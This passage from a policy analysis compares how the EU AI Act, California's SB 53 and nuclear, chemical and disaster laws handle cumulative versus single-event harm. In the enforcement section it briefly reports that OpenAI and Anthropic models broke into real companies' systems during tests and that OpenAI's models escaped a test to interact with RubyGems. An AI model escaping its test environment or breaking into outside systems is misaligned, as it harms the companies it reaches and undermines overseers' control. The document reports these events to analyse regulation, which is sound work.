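Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Like the American definition, this rule applies to individual events, but its threshold is far lower. A single death qualifies, as does a breach of fundamental rights obligations in which no one is hurt. The code sets reporting deadlines of two days for incidents affecting infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm. It also states that harm to health can be mental.

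A low threshold can reveal cumulative harm even though the rule does not add incidents together. If a developer had good reason to suspect that its chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in different homes over a year, it would have to report each death under the code, and the AI Office could add them up. None of the 60 would count as harm from a catastrophic risk under the American definition.

Under the code, a developer may put several similar incidents into one report if they happen within the reporting deadline for the first. It must also report any connected patterns that its monitoring detects, including aggregate data on near misses. The developer enters start and end dates on the form, whereas California asks for "the date", so the code's form suits a harm that lasts for months.

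The ten million small frauds would still go unreported, because a $200 loss is hard to call serious harm to property. The combined loss of $2 billion would qualify only if the AI Office treated all the frauds as one incident.

The definition of a *widespread infringement* in Article 3(61) comes much closer to a rule for cumulative harm. It covers an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests. Either the affected people must be in at least two member states other than those where the conduct took place or the company is based, or the same operator must be committing infringements with common features in at least three member states at the same time.

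For example, a company might sell a recruitment program that illegally gives women lower scores in Germany, Spain and Poland. Each applicant loses one chance of a job, and few will find out why. The program could still be a widespread infringement, since the test depends on the number of countries and on common features, and does not require serious harm to any one person. Frauds that unconnected people commit with an AI model would be harder to classify this way, because the fraudsters are not the same operator. A lawyer would have to show that the model's developer had itself broken a law that protects individuals.

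| Term | Amount of harm | How separate harms count | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | "Significant impact", with no figure | Together, if the risk meets the other conditions | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Serious incident | One death is enough | Separately, though reports can group them | The same providers, and providers of high-risk AI systems |
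| Widespread infringement | No figure, but people in several countries | Together, if the infringement meets the test | Providers of high-risk AI systems |

As the last column shows, Article 73's requirement to report a widespread infringement within two days applies only to providers of *high-risk AI systems*, a category for products used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing. Article 55, which covers the most advanced models, mentions only serious incidents. The EU therefore has a legal test for harm to collective interests but does not apply it to the most advanced models.

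Even for high-risk systems, the test may have little effect for some time. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes that would postpone the main rules for these systems until December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* now calls August 2, 2026 the original date for most of the Act's rules, and reports that the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft in May 2026. The omnibus proposal did not change the definition of systemic risk or postpone the duties that go with it.

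### Vagueness and overreach

"Significant impact" and "at scale" have no numerical definitions, and the code leaves companies to interpret them. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* warned that this gave providers wide discretion to decide whether election manipulation was serious enough to count, and called it risky to handle such a critical issue through a code of practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions on persuasion in 2025, which supports the warning.

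AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) is more favourable, arguing that the code turns the Act's general requirements into concrete standards. This is convincing for the four listed risks, for which the code requires tiers, tests and reports, but less so for other risks. The American figures also leave some vagueness, since California's act gives an exact number of casualties but does not define "incident". But a company can more easily ignore cumulative harm under a vague standard, because it can always conclude that the impact is not significant.

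In its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft*, Hugging Face objected to the choice of main risks and hoped that regular updates would let companies focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead. Part of this criticism is now weaker, because models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests, making cyberattacks and loss of control immediate concerns too. The evidence on fraud and mental health is still as strong as before, and the code does not prevent a company from assessing both.

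Several companies complained that the rules went too far. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the scope of the Act. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed with reservations and that xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". xAI's complaint is not much of an argument against the definition of systemic risk, because xAI signed the safety chapter and said that part of the Act and the code promotes safety.

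The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code of practice, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Companies could refuse, as Meta did, but Bertuzzi reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The code's chairs also worried that the Act would cover too many models. They noted estimates that hundreds of models would pass its computing threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to raise the threshold or let providers contest it quickly. This would reduce the number of companies with duties but not the range of risks the remaining companies have to consider, which the chairs also wanted to narrow.

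### Enforcement up to December 2026

Shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's chairs had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. They also wanted a separate unit to follow frontier AI developments, because they thought existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines.

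The office began with requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the first ones went to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). They covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Answers about monitoring could provide evidence of cumulative harm, such as how many accounts a developer closes for fraud. Security and external evaluation have more to do with sudden disasters.

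The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins that their models carried out during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

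It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's position that the duties apply across a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replies that the Act is product legislation, built around putting things on the market, and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

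The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could help the Commission because a model that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. But the developers had planned simulations, and the Act's definition of real-world testing seems to describe trials that a company sets up on purpose. The Commission would have an easier case if the model involved was already on sale. It could also rely on what the developer failed to do, since people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

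In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required. The EU code requires a report on a serious breach even if nobody is injured, whereas California's act usually would not.

Experts also disagree about what the AI Office should do if it finds a violation. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, thinks the office's powers are sufficient but wants the Commission to give it more political backing, money and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that removing a model from the market would achieve much by itself, because a company can say that it has shut the model down and moved on to another. Pandit suggests that regulators specify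 which safeguards they can demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

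## Event thresholds in disaster, nuclear and industrial accident law

Laws on nuclear power, chemical plants and natural disasters addressed both sudden and slow harm long before anyone regulated AI. They also use event thresholds, some far lower than those in the state AI acts. But most of these thresholds determine who gets help, or who has to file a report, after an accident or disaster. Other rules limit the small doses and emissions that add up over years.

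### Extraordinary nuclear occurrences

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. In 1966, Congress added special rules for an *extraordinary nuclear occurrence*, an event that releases a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material beyond the site and causes substantial offsite damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether an accident qualifies. The accident must meet both of the criteria in *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR).

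The first part, which concerns the release, is met if someone offsite received, or could have received, more than 20 rem to the whole body, 30 rem to the thyroid or 60 rem to the skin. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American gets about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) It is also met if at least 100 square metres of offsite property is contaminated above certain levels.

The second part concerns the damage. Any one of these findings is enough:

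- Five or more people offsite die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury.
- One person suffers at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people suffer at least $5,000 each, and the total is at least $1 million.

The last finding covers damage spread across many people, such as losses of $5,000 each by 200 households. The release criterion also covers an event made up of "one or more related happenings", a short aggregation rule of a kind the state AI acts lack. All the damage must still come from that one event, and the 30-day limit on injuries excludes most radiation-induced cancers, which take years to appear. The dollar figures date from 1968, and prices have risen about ninefold since then, so the financial threshold is now much lower in real terms.

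If the NRC finds that an extraordinary nuclear occurrence has happened, claimants no longer have to prove negligence, defendants can't argue that a claimant was partly to blame, and claimants may have more time to sue. Claimants still have to prove that the accident harmed them and how much they lost. Without the finding, they can still sue under ordinary state law, but compensation is harder to win.

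### Three Mile Island

The only serious test of these criteria came after March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. NRC's *Determination* (1980) concluded that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence because the release was too small. To get an upper limit, the staff imagined a person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was highest. Even this person's dose was 4 to 25 times too low to meet the criteria. The highest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than a nuclear plant may now give a member of the public in an ordinary year.

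The commissioners treated the thresholds as a guide, since measurements of radiation are always uncertain. They would have accepted a realistic estimate in the range of "tens of rems" without insisting on exactly 20. But they refused to rely on a scenario from lawyers for local residents in which a child stayed downwind at the site boundary for all 43 days of iodine releases.

The damage was harder to assess. Residents had evacuated, businesses had lost money, and plaintiffs had sued over mental suffering and lower property values. The NRC made no finding on whether this was substantial damage. It thought Congress probably had in mind a sudden release that injured people and contaminated property, rather than a long accident that caused anxiety and some evacuation. By 2000, payments for damages and expenses had passed $70 million, 14 times the $5 million criterion, although it is unclear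 how much of that would have counted.

The two-part test resembles the combination of a severity threshold and a conduct list in the state AI acts. In both, a large loss qualifies only if it comes about in a specified way. But the consequences of not qualifying are very different. Residents near Three Mile Island collected more than $70 million without a finding that the accident met the test, whereas California does not require developers to assess a risk that falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

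The NRC also had to decide when the accident ended. Its staff chose May 9, when releases from the reactor fell back within the limits for normal operation, and treated any later release above those limits as a separate incident. Insurers have had trouble deciding when an incident ends, and a court interpreting SB 53 would too, but the end can be fairly clear if regulators have already defined normal operation.

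### A threshold for many small doses

The difficulties at Three Mile Island led the NRC to propose three alternative sets of criteria in 1985. One of them would have recognized substantial damage if an accident produced a *collective dose*, the sum of everyone's individual doses, of 100,000 person-rem within 50 miles of the plant. One million people who each received 0.1 rem would have reached it:

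1,000,000 × 0.1 rem = 100,000 person-rem.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body that recommends dose limits, puts the risk of harm from cancer at roughly 5% per 100 rem. If that rate holds at very low doses, the expected number of deaths is about

100,000 × 0.0005 = 50.

Fifty deaths is almost exactly California's casualty threshold, but doctors could not identify which 50 of the million people the accident had killed. The ICRP warns against calculating deaths from trivial doses to large populations because the risk at such doses is very uncertain. The figure also would not have helped the residents near Three Mile Island, where federal scientists estimated a collective dose of about 3,300 person-rem.

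NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) withdrew all three options and kept the 1968 criteria. The main objection to the collective dose option was that it would also have lowered the threshold for a substantial release from 20 rem to 5 rem, a dose that does not normally make people feel ill. The NRC gave no separate reason for rejecting a collective dose, so its decision is little evidence of whether such a measure was workable. The same notice answered a 1979 petition for looser criteria. The consumer group that filed the petition complained about the wait in Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).

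### Occurrences with the same origin

Outside the United States, liability for nuclear accidents mostly follows the Paris and Vienna groups of treaties. The Nuclear Energy Agency's consolidated text of the *Paris Convention* (2023) defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence or series of occurrences having the same origin which causes nuclear damage". The Vienna Convention uses the same wording, as does the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025), a British edition of a 1997 treaty. That treaty also covers the cost of preventing damage when there is a grave and imminent threat.

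Ten leaks on different days are one incident if they share an origin, such as one cracked pipe, but ten incidents if they come from unrelated faults. The definition does not require a sudden occurrence, so a slow leak could qualify. For AI, the same wording would probably treat the 80 injuries from a flawed model update as one incident, along with nerve agent attacks on ten trains under a single plan as another. Whether the acts of unconnected fraudsters form one incident would be open to argument, much as it is under the cause test in insurance law.

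The treaties, however, had a different reason for grouping occurrences. An operator's liability is usually capped per incident, and the current Paris Convention requires the cap to be at least €700 million. Ten incidents can have ten separate caps, so treating them as one incident may reduce what victims receive. NEA's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary, explains that a nuclear accident could be so large that national insurers have to pool their resources. An insurer needs to know the most it could have to pay, which is easier to calculate for one incident than for everything that might happen at a plant in fifty years.

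Vasquez Maignan (2024), in *Nuclear Liability*, describes these treaties as exceptional regimes for risks that ordinary law handles badly. Where existing legal processes are good enough, the treaties leave the risk to them. Their drafters could do this because separate health and safety rules already applied to nuclear plants.

### Yearly dose limits

Under eCFR's *Dose limits for individual members of the public*, a licensed operation, including any American nuclear plant, may not give any member of the public more than 0.1 rem in a year, apart from background radiation, medical treatment and a few other sources. The limit applies to the year's total, whether it comes from one leak or from tiny daily releases. The threshold for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence is 20 rem, which is 200 times higher.

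The NRC deliberately keeps the two figures separate. The yearly limit includes a large safety factor, so exceeding it is a reason for concern but would not usually cause substantial injury. The NRC also warns that its event criteria do not mark the level at which radiation becomes harmful, or even the level at which people should take protective action.

Under Section 20.1302, a plant can measure or calculate the radiation dose to the person likely to receive the most, or show that its average releases over the year stay within set concentrations. It does not have to monitor every neighbour. The rule works because doses can be measured and added together across days.

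A limit on each person's dose still permits a large collective dose. The million people in the earlier example could each receive 0.1 rem without the plant exceeding the limit. The regulations therefore let the NRC restrict a plant's total releases to keep the collective dose down, and require plants to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the limit.

ALARA depends on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The evidence for this is strong at high doses and weak at low ones. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so a few extra deaths from very small doses are almost impossible to detect.

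In July 2026, the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA but keep the dose limits. It argues that plants have kept reducing tiny doses without a reasonable stopping point, and that inspectors may enforce such a subjective rule inconsistently. NRC (2026) presents the change as making regulation clearer without reducing safety. The change would save the whole industry only an estimated $9.5 million a year. The proposal did not replace the linear model that underlies ALARA. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the NRC found too little scientific support for a dose below which radiation is categorically safe, and AIP, a physics organization, quotes the NRC's view that the linear model is still the most appropriate basis for protection.

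If the linear model is right, removing ALARA could allow more cumulative harm even though the limits stay the same. Pappas (2026) notes in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the NRC expects the remaining standards and industry practices to keep doses low. That may well be true of existing plants, which have already paid for most of their shielding, but doses are harder to predict for reactors that companies have yet to design.

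### Compensation for long exposure

Other laws compensate people who became ill after years of exposure, and generally require less proof than an ordinary court would. The U.S. Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which Congress revived and expanded in July 2025, pays $100,000 to people who lived in certain areas during nuclear weapons tests and later developed a listed disease. Claimants do not have to show that radiation caused the disease.

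A separate American program for nuclear weapons workers estimates the probability that radiation caused a worker's cancer. It pays if the upper end of that estimate's very wide margin of error is at least 50%. Britain's nuclear employers and trade unions run a scheme that starts paying at a lower probability and pays more as the probability rises. If there is a 20% chance that work caused someone's cancer, they can get a quarter of the full amount.

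The British approach would suit the earlier example of overdose deaths that each have a one-in-five chance of being due to a model. That chance is too low for a normal lawsuit but just high enough for a quarter payment. Nuclear workers, however, wear dosimeters, and their employers keep the results for decades. A scheme for chatbot users would need some record of who received which advice and a way to estimate how much it raised their risk.

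### Major accidents at chemical plants

In 1976, a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud of dioxin. The cloud killed nobody immediately, but it injured children's skin, and researchers spent decades studying cancer among the residents. European legislators responded with a series of laws. The latest is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III.

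European Union industrial accident law defines a *major accident* as an occurrence, such as a major emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments at a site and leads to serious danger, "immediate or delayed", to health or the environment. The definition does not require anyone to be hurt.

The numbers are in an annex and determine which accidents a country must report to the European Commission. They are very low by the standards of the AI acts:

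| Type of harm | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 |
| Injuries on the site | 6 people in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Injuries outside the site | 1 person in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Evacuation or confinement | More than 2 hours, and at least 500 person-hours |
| Property damage outside the site | €500,000 |
| Harm in another country | Any major accident with effects there |

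Person-hours are a simple way to add up small harms. If 100 people leave their homes for five hours, the total of 500 person-hours reaches the threshold, even though each person has only been inconvenienced. As with collective dose, all the harms must come from the same accident.

Under the EU's Seveso III Directive, some accidents are reportable even if they harm nobody. A fire, explosion or accidental discharge must be reported if it involves at least 5% of the quantity of a dangerous substance that puts a site under the directive's stricter rules. For chlorine, that quantity is 25 tonnes, so an accidental discharge of 1.25 tonnes is enough. The directive also asks countries to report near misses of particular technical interest. Under California's AI act, in contrast, even the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if someone is hurt.

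The words "uncontrolled developments" mostly exclude ordinary pollution. A burst valve that releases two tonnes of a toxic gas in an hour could be a major accident, but a plant that releases the same amount through its chimney over a year, as its permit allows, is operating normally, even if the slower release makes more people ill.

A different law, the Industrial Emissions Directive, requires large plants to have a permit that limits how much of each pollutant they may emit over a given period. The limits are based on what the best available techniques can achieve. If an area would still fail an environmental quality standard, the regulator can impose stricter conditions. It can therefore respond to the combined pollution from ten factories even if each one is within its usual limit.

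### Major disasters and the Flint water crisis

In the United States, the Stafford Act lets the president declare a *major disaster* and release federal money. The event must be a natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane or drought, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. The damage must be beyond what the state and local governments can handle. A broader category, the *emergency*, covers any occasion when federal help is needed to save lives or protect property and public health.

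The act has no dollar threshold, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides the cost of repairing public facilities by the state's population and compares the result with an indicator. The indicator was $1 per resident when FEMA adopted it, and had risen with inflation to $1.89 by the 2025 fiscal year. A state with ten million people would need about $18.9 million in eligible costs to reach it. FEMA also considers whether the state has had other disasters in the previous 12 months, so several medium-sized storms can strengthen a request, though the state does not simply add up their costs.

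In April 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it to prevent corrosion. Lead from old pipes got into the drinking water, and the city did not switch back until October 2015. The following January, Governor Rick Snyder asked for a major disaster declaration, estimating that new pipes and temporary supplies could cost up to $96 million. FEMA's indicator was then about $1.41 per resident, which for Michigan came to

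9.88 million × $1.41 ≈ $13.9 million.

President Obama refused Snyder's request mainly because the contamination was neither a natural catastrophe nor a fire, flood or explosion. The size of the loss mattered less, although not all of Snyder's estimate would have been eligible. Snyder appealed, comparing the slow damage to the pipes with a flood, and lost. Obama had declared an emergency instead, which paid for bottled water and filters but limited federal aid to $5 million at first. Congress approved another $100 million for Flint in December 2016.

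The Stafford Act can cover slow harm. Its list of natural catastrophes includes droughts. In 2020, President Trump declared COVID-19 a major disaster in every state, although the act does not mention disease, and FEMA's official "incident period" for the pandemic lasted more than three years. Flint's harm was also slow, building up over many glasses of water, but its exclusion is better explained by its cause, which falls outside the act's list, much as conduct can fall outside a law that lists the conduct it covers. Presidents also face far more pressure to read the act generously for a nationwide pandemic than for one city's water.

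Flint was also covered by an exposure rule designed for this kind of harm, but the rule failed because the officials responsible for it did not apply it honestly. Since 1991, federal regulations have required water suppliers to act if more than a tenth of their samples contain over 15 parts per billion of lead. Michigan officials did not require proper corrosion control, and in 2015 they kept the city's official result below that level by leaving out two samples with high readings.

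### Slow disasters in the EU Solidarity Fund

The EU set up its Solidarity Fund after severe floods in 2002 to help countries pay for emergency work and repairs. Under the fund's rules, a *major natural disaster* is one that causes direct damage of more than €3 billion at 2011 prices, or more than 0.6% of a country's gross national income. For a country with an income of €20 billion, the threshold is €120 million. Regional disasters have a lower threshold, normally 1.5% of the region's economic output.

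A percentage threshold makes sense for a relief fund, because the same flood can overwhelm Malta and barely affect Germany's budget. It would make less sense for AI harms, which can have victims in a hundred countries. The state AI acts use fixed figures, so their thresholds do not depend on where the victims live or how well they can absorb the loss.

The fund's original application deadline made drought claims difficult but not impossible. Countries had to apply within ten weeks of the first damage, but a drought's first damage has no clear date, and the worst may come after the ten weeks have passed. Cyprus still received €7.6 million for a drought in 2008.

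A reform in 2014 extended the deadline to 12 weeks and kept the severity threshold. For a *progressively unfolding* disaster, such as a drought, the 12 weeks now start when public authorities first take official action against its effects. Legislators chose an event that leaves a record, such as an order to ration water, rather than trying to decide when a drought begins.

In 2020, the EU extended its Solidarity Fund to major public health emergencies, with a threshold of €1.5 billion in public spending or 0.3% of national income. Millions of separate infections can count together because the threshold applies to total spending. Someone still has to decide that the infections belong to one emergency, which is easy for a new virus but would be much harder for ten million unconnected frauds.

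### Event rules and exposure rules

The table compares what each event threshold does with the main rules for slower harm.

| Law | What the event threshold triggers | Separate rules for slow harm |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Easier compensation claims | Yearly dose limits, ALARA, compensation for long exposure |
| Paris and Vienna conventions | Special liability and insurance rules | National dose limits |
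| Seveso III annex | A report to the European Commission | Emission permits, air quality standards |
| Stafford Act | Federal disaster aid | Depends on the hazard, such as limits on lead in water |
| EU Solidarity Fund | EU money for emergency work and repairs | Mostly national and EU environmental law |

Natural disasters have no real exposure rule because permits cannot control them. Relief funds have instead stretched their definitions to cover slower events. Hazards that companies create are much more consistently covered by both event thresholds and exposure rules. This gives legislators a good reason to keep event thresholds narrow, because a chemical plant can need a permit for its routine emissions even if they do not count as a "major accident".

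The AI acts use their severity threshold to select the risks a developer must examine in advance, whereas the figures in nuclear and disaster law mostly matter after an event. Seveso III also requires companies to plan ahead, but it covers sites based on how much of a dangerous substance they hold, much as the AI acts cover models based on computing power. Operators must then prevent major accidents, which need only involve "serious danger". They must plan for an accident that could kill ten people, even though that is below the AI acts' threshold of 51. Seveso III is a precedent for concentrating on accidents, but it gives little support for such a high severity threshold.

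### Whether AI has anything like a dose

California has one law that comes close to an exposure rule, the companion chatbot act SB 243. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The act does not set a maximum number of referrals. No widely known law limits how much fraud or dangerous advice a general-purpose model may contribute to in a year.

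Choosing what to measure is part of the difficulty. Radiation protection has a unit, a way to add doses together and a rough estimate of the harm each unit does. For a chatbot, a regulator could count conversations with people who show signs of suicidal planning, but nobody knows how many deaths a million such conversations cause, and they might prevent more than they cause. The possibility of a net benefit is much harder to dismiss for chatbots than for radiation. Some critics of the linear model argue that small doses of radiation are beneficial, but the NRC found no compelling evidence for this in 2021.

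A failure rate would be a better candidate. A company can estimate how often its model gives unacceptable answers about self-harm or misstates the dose of a medicine, then multiply that rate by the number of conversations to estimate total failures, much like a polluter's total emissions. OpenAI has measured inadequate answers about suicide, although the clinicians who assessed them often disagreed. A regulator could limit the failure rate without knowing exactly how many injuries result, just as air quality rules limit pollution without identifying the people it kills. However, companies might respond by making their models refuse every medical question, which would hurt users who have no doctor to ask.

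Harm from fraud is even harder to measure, because it happens outside the developer's systems. A nuclear plant's operator can measure radiation at the fence, but an AI company that can see its model wrote 50,000 messages about late parcels usually can't see how many were scams or how much the recipients lost. Banks may know the losses without knowing which model wrote the messages.

Measuring a model's normal error rate would help to define an incident, even if the law set no limit on that rate. Suppose a model normally misstates a dangerous dose in one of every million medical answers. After an update, the rate rises to 50 in a million, and the company takes six weeks to bring it back down. A regulator using the NRC's method from Three Mile Island could treat those six weeks as one incident and count all the injuries from that period together. Without a normal rate for comparison, each injury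 would look like a separate mistake.

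## Whether catastrophe laws should cover cumulative harm

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, discussed its scope on the podcast *Scaling Laws* soon after Newsom signed it (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He distinguished "the catastrophic risk that our legislation dealt with" from algorithmic discrimination, job losses and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. He had no AI bill planned for 2026 but expected good work from colleagues. He named Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Steve Padilla as active on AI, and Buffy Wicks as someone who had worked on protecting children on social media. Within a year, those three had written Adam's Law, California's second act on companion chatbots.

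The division of labour Wiener described exists, at least for children who use chatbots. Critics of narrow catastrophe laws doubt that it covers harm that builds up slowly among everyone else.

### The case for a narrow law

Part of the case against covering cumulative harm is political. A frontier law that also covered fraud and mental health would give more companies a reason to fight it, and might not pass. Wiener recalls that both supporters and opponents of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, said it contained things it did not.

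State legislators had mostly neglected catastrophic risk. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) counted 1,071 AI bills across the 50 states that year, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that only a few addressed potential catastrophes. That is a good reason to have a law on catastrophes, but it is weaker evidence about whether the other bills, most of which never pass, deal adequately with everything else.

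The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is an odd argument for the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes fraud and sexualized images even though both were already happening in large numbers.

A better argument is that companies need a clear line they can apply before release. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* credits the catastrophic risk standard with turning abstract debates into a duty that regulators and courts can evaluate. But the figures make the line look clearer than it is, because SB 53 does not define "incident", and neither do the other regulations that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares. The exact figures also seem to matter little for testing, since OpenAI uses almost the same capability tiers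 for weapons under two very different casualty thresholds. Most of the clarity therefore comes from the list of covered conduct. A legislature could keep that list short and drop the single-incident test without making the law much harder to apply.

### Tracing scattered harm

Investigators can often trace a large attack to the tools behind it, but they can rarely do the same for scattered harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten AI incidents, including the Grok images and psychological harm from chatbots. In those two cases, they could not determine for any single interaction whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of both psychological harm and possible therapeutic benefits from AI, but the samples are small and long-term studies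 are lacking.

This is a strong objection to fining a developer for its share of the total harm. It is much weaker against a duty to investigate, which is most of what SB 53 imposes, because a developer can sometimes measure an effect on a whole population without tracing individual cases.

Suppose a company gives an update to 10 million randomly chosen users and leaves another 10 million on the old version. If 0.15% of the second group show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, that is 15,000 people. A 5% increase would add 750 people in the first group. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about

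√(15,000 + 15,000) ≈ 173,

so the company would almost certainly notice the increase. It still wouldn't know how many people had hurt themselves, and the comparison only works while some users keep the old version. But outsiders can't run this experiment at all. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers have most of the relevant data and the least incentive to report it, which is a reason for making some reporting compulsory.

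### Free speech

Regulating persuasion is constitutionally difficult in the United States because the First Amendment protects most political argument, including much that is misleading. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds. A law that limited how persuasive a chatbot could be about taxes would probably be struck down too.

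A duty to disclose is easier to defend. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court decision that Frazier and colleagues discuss, the government can require businesses to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Wiener thinks safety disclosures are as legitimate as the financial filings companies already make. An experimental result, such as a model moving opinion by five points on a 100-point scale, is arguably just a fact. A rule that made the developer call its own model "manipulative" would be much easier to challenge.

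The free-speech objection also applies to only some kinds of cumulative harm. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, and a requirement to test whether a model misstates drug doses has little to do with political speech.

### Attention to rare disasters

Adding common harms to a catastrophe law could distract people from rare ones. A state office that receives thousands of pages about scam messages might miss two paragraphs about a model that can help make a virus. Reason Foundation worries that SB 53's quarterly summaries, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the true risks. That warning is about reports on catastrophic risk, but requiring them to cover more subjects would presumably make the problem worse.

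Sending the reports to different offices would help. Under SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, operators report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, while developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer's own safety staff might still have to study both kinds of harm, but testing whether a model helps with weapons and studying users' mental health take different enough skills that a large company would probably use separate teams.

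Gomez and colleagues explain why incident reporting is hard to apply to harms such as chatbot dependence. They call these harms *standing conditions* because they affect many people continuously and have no clear beginning or end. If companies had to file a report whenever total harm passed a threshold, a popular model might exceed it every week, and officials would soon stop paying attention. But officials would not hear about these harms if they never triggered a report. This is a good reason not to simply add up harms under the existing reporting rules, although a rule could instead require a report when harm rises unusually.

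### The missing duty to look

Complaints about a narrow focus began before SB 53. In 2024, the cognitive scientist Marcus supported SB 1047 in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, but thought it did too little about other problems and that people might forget them once the bill had passed or failed. He quoted Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, who opposed the bill and complained that it largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes.

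California's legislators addressed some cumulative harm separately in SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. Lofgren's contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks is also weaker now that models have broken into real companies' systems. But her complaint about what SB 1047 left out still applies to its successor, SB 53. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report behind SB 53 discussed deepfakes, hallucinations and job losses alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The legislature's definition of catastrophic risk was much narrower.

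Some scholars object to the idea of catastrophe behind such definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's future, as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) replies that smaller social and ethical harms could accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes the related criticism that AI regulation in general treats risks as properties of a system and their effects as fairly local.

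These criticisms are reasonable, but they are hard to turn into instructions for one company. No developer can test before release whether its model, three competitors' models and a wave of bank fraud will together destroy trust in phone calls. A government agency with data from many companies would be better placed to try. The argument is easier to apply to the American thresholds, since a developer could estimate whether scattered injuries might exceed 50 without predicting how a whole society will be affected.

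A more practical problem is that SB 53 imposes no duty to look for cumulative harm. It will therefore generate very little evidence about such harm, and legislators who wait for its results may conclude that there is nothing to act on. Singer and colleagues write that further steps should follow the act, but those they recommend in their summary concern testing, serious incidents and AI that improves itself.

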